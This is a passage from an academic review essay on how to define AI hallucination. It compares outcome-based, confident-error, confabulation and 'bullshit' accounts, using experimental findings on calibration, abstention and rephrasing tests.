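Liu and colleagues may be able to avoid this problem, because they also write that hallucination concerns "the implied world those outputs assume", which a reader can work out from the answer without examining the model's internals. Both "3 July" and "Arctic fox" imply a false world. They also concede that a model with an excellent internal picture can hallucinate by making overconfident statements when it has only partial information. But on this reading, many incentive errors are hallucinations too, because a confident false answer implies a false world whatever caused it. The consistent version of the theory defines hallucination by outcome, so it covers both the fork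 and the birthday but leaves open what went wrong inside the model.

### Errors without a warning

Yona and colleagues define hallucination as confident error, meaning incorrect information stated without appropriate qualification. If the date is wrong, "The birthday is 3 July" is a hallucination, but "possibly 3 July, though I am guessing" is not.

This is a failure of what Yona and colleagues call discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. It is not a failure of calibration in the statistical sense, and better calibration would not fix it. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 60% confidence, 60% are right. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could assign 60% to every answer, be right 60% of the time and count as perfectly calibrated, although its confidence would not help identify the wrong answers. The 2023 theorem that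 calibrated models must hallucinate supports the same distinction, because an error that calibrated models make cannot simply be bad calibration.

When a model's confidence doesn't separate its right answers well from its wrong ones, removing errors by abstaining also removes many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly and is more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one 71% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers, or about 390 of the 750 it would give to 1,000 questions. If its confidence ranks such pairs correctly 85% of the time, near the top of the published results they reviewed, it still has to withhold about 28%. The loss becomes small only at 95% or more.

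Yona and colleagues instead propose that a model keep answering but match its wording to its intrinsic uncertainty, which is how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three conflicting dates, which indicates high uncertainty, so it should have hedged. Some wrong answers stay the same however often the question is repeated. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and say that only adding knowledge can fix them. That claim is too strong, because Simhi and colleagues found confident errors about facts that models had already stored.

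The evidence comes from short factual questions. Hedging could also work for captions, but invented objects can persist across answers about the same image, as many did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Yona and colleagues think that models that handle images can still improve their basic accuracy substantially before poor discrimination becomes the main limit. Their concept covers both errors, but they expect different work to matter most for each at present.

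Most research doesn't yet separate confident errors from expressed doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The study also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had.

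### Confabulation

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception with no external object, and an illusion is a misperception of a real one. Confabulation is a false account that fills a gap in memory, often after brain damage, without intent to deceive. By analogy, the invented birthday is a confabulation, and the handbag that LLaVA reported in some folds of clothing is closer to an illusion. The licence plate that Gemini 3 Pro described when there was no image may be closest to a clinical hallucination, although there is no evidence that the model formed a percept of it. All these terms fit imperfectly, because the models predict the next token in the same way whether the result is true or false.

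Kim and colleagues define "confabulation" with a test. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, but without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. If no version is right but at least one expresses doubt, they call it expressed uncertainty and don't count it as hallucination.

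They applied this test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia questions and SimpleQA, using ten rephrasings.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One added instruction invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

When a single instruction allowed the models to decline, they expressed uncertainty in most cases where they had confabulated, but the share of semantic illusions hardly changed. The first result agrees with the evidence that models often fabricate because they fail to refuse.

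The labels also predicted which errors a remedy could correct. Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. The difference in detection was less clear. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the seven methods missed about a third of both kinds of error. When one instruction encouraged doubt, they missed half of the remaining confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions, but individual methods varied widely. On average, they gave their highest hallucination scores to answers in the uncertainty group, which are not hallucinations under this definition.

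Part of the difference in how often correction succeeds follows from how the errors were labelled. If one change of wording can produce the right answer, another kind of change probably can too. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use rephrasing. This shows that the methods weren't simply repeating the test, but not that semantic illusions and confabulations have different causes, since the right answer may just be more probable in one group than in the other. A label that predicts whether correction will succeed is still useful for choosing a remedy, even without a causal explanation.

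Nobody in this study tested pictures, and the method would need changes first. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has a probability of

1 − (1/2)^10 = 99.9%

of being right at least once in ten rephrasings, so almost every wrong answer on POPE would look like a semantic illusion. For a model that guesses birthdays at random, the probability is 1 − (364/365)^10, or 2.7%. The test would therefore suit open questions about images better. LLaVA's potted plant would come close to a semantic illusion, although the short question that recovers the right answer also names the plant, which may count as a hint. A spoon that the encoder failed to capture would stay missing under every rephrasing. The test would call a confident wrong answer about it a confabulation, although the fault lies in vision and has nothing to do with memory. So the test may extend to pictures even if the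 clinical word doesn't.

### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. In 2024, Hicks and colleagues argued that this describes ChatGPT better than lying or hallucination does. The philosopher Fisher (2024) replied that their case rests on a purely negative idea of indifference, in which having no attitude towards the truth is enough. "Soft" bullshit also requires no intention to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing, so a machine without a mind could produce it.

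This account covers the invented fork and the invented birthday, but it also covers the correctly reported plate and knife. The same process produced all of them, so by this account the true parts of the caption are bullshit too. The account may be a fair warning about trusting language models, but it doesn't distinguish errors from correct output, and it cannot explain why a model gets one object right and the next one wrong.

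Fisher doubts that a machine without intentions can be a speaker, and proposes a substitute called mindless bullshitting. A system does this when it answers a factual question with a statement without having assessed whether the statement is true. A system designed to check its drafts against a source does not bullshit in this sense, even if the source is poor and the answer is false. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, and it described a garden party in the summer of 1992. In November it replied that there was no record of any such incident. But other users could still get invented stories, so the improvement may not reflect a new check.

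It is unclear how this applies to captions. Fisher asks whether information that could confirm or refute a statement constrains what the system produces. The photograph constrains a caption, though imperfectly, but nothing in a closed-book prompt constrains the date of a birthday, so the birthday is a clearer case than the fork on that criterion. But if the definition requires the system to check a finished sentence against such information, both outputs fail, because attending to a photograph while producing a caption is not a check of that kind.

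Other replies question whether the word is useful. Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that the charge has implausible implications and that such rhetoric is counterproductive in education. Routledge's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025) asks for concepts that target specific kinds of faulty output instead of a blanket moral judgement. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) keeps the word but measures indifference to truth, and concludes from tests on two small Llama models that training on human feedback systematically increases this indifference. If so, indifference is a matter of degree that developers can change, rather than a fixed property of all language models.

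### What a concept of hallucination has to do

A concept of hallucination can group errors by outcome, or it can be meant to predict what causes them, how to detect them and how to fix them. Both kinds of concept are useful in medicine. "Fever" groups patients by a measurement, and it is useful even though infections and heatstroke need different treatment. "Malaria" groups patients by a cause, so doctors know which blood test to order and which drug to give.

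To define hallucination by outcome, researchers only need to agree on what an output claims, which reference decides whether the claim is false, and how to treat hedges and unsupported details. The consistent version of the unified definition is based on outcome, and so is the definition by confident error, which adds a condition about wording. Neither requires the errors about the fork and the birthday to share an internal mechanism. To compare error rates, however, researchers would also have to score abstention the same way for pictures and for facts, which existing tests don't do.

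For hallucination to be a predictive concept, learning that an error is a hallucination would have to help a researcher guess which components produced it, which detector would catch it and which remedy would remove it. It would also have to help more than a narrower label would. If a model's invented objects and invented facts responded to the same intervention, but unfaithful summaries and misread pictures were even more alike, "failure to use the input" would be the better concept for an engineer.

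Using separate terms for separate causes works only if the causes can be separated in practice. Research on machine translation has had some success in separating them. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) connected hallucinations that appear after small input changes with a theory about rare training examples. They also showed that particular patterns of noise in the training data could produce two other kinds, translations detached from the source and translations that repeat themselves. The causes of invented objects are harder to separate. If a blurred patch and an association between kitchens and forks together lead a model to report a fork that isn't there, a vocabulary based on single causes would need two names for the same error.

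The rephrasing test suggests grouping errors by whether the model can reach the right answer with what it already has, regardless of whether they involve pictures or text. "Arctic fox" and the potted plant would then belong in one group, and the unlearned birthday and the uncaptured spoon in the other. This would be the better predictive concept only if errors within each group responded to similar remedies across pictures and text. Elicitation or better decoding should help when the answer is within reach; otherwise, the system should need new information from a document or a clearer image.
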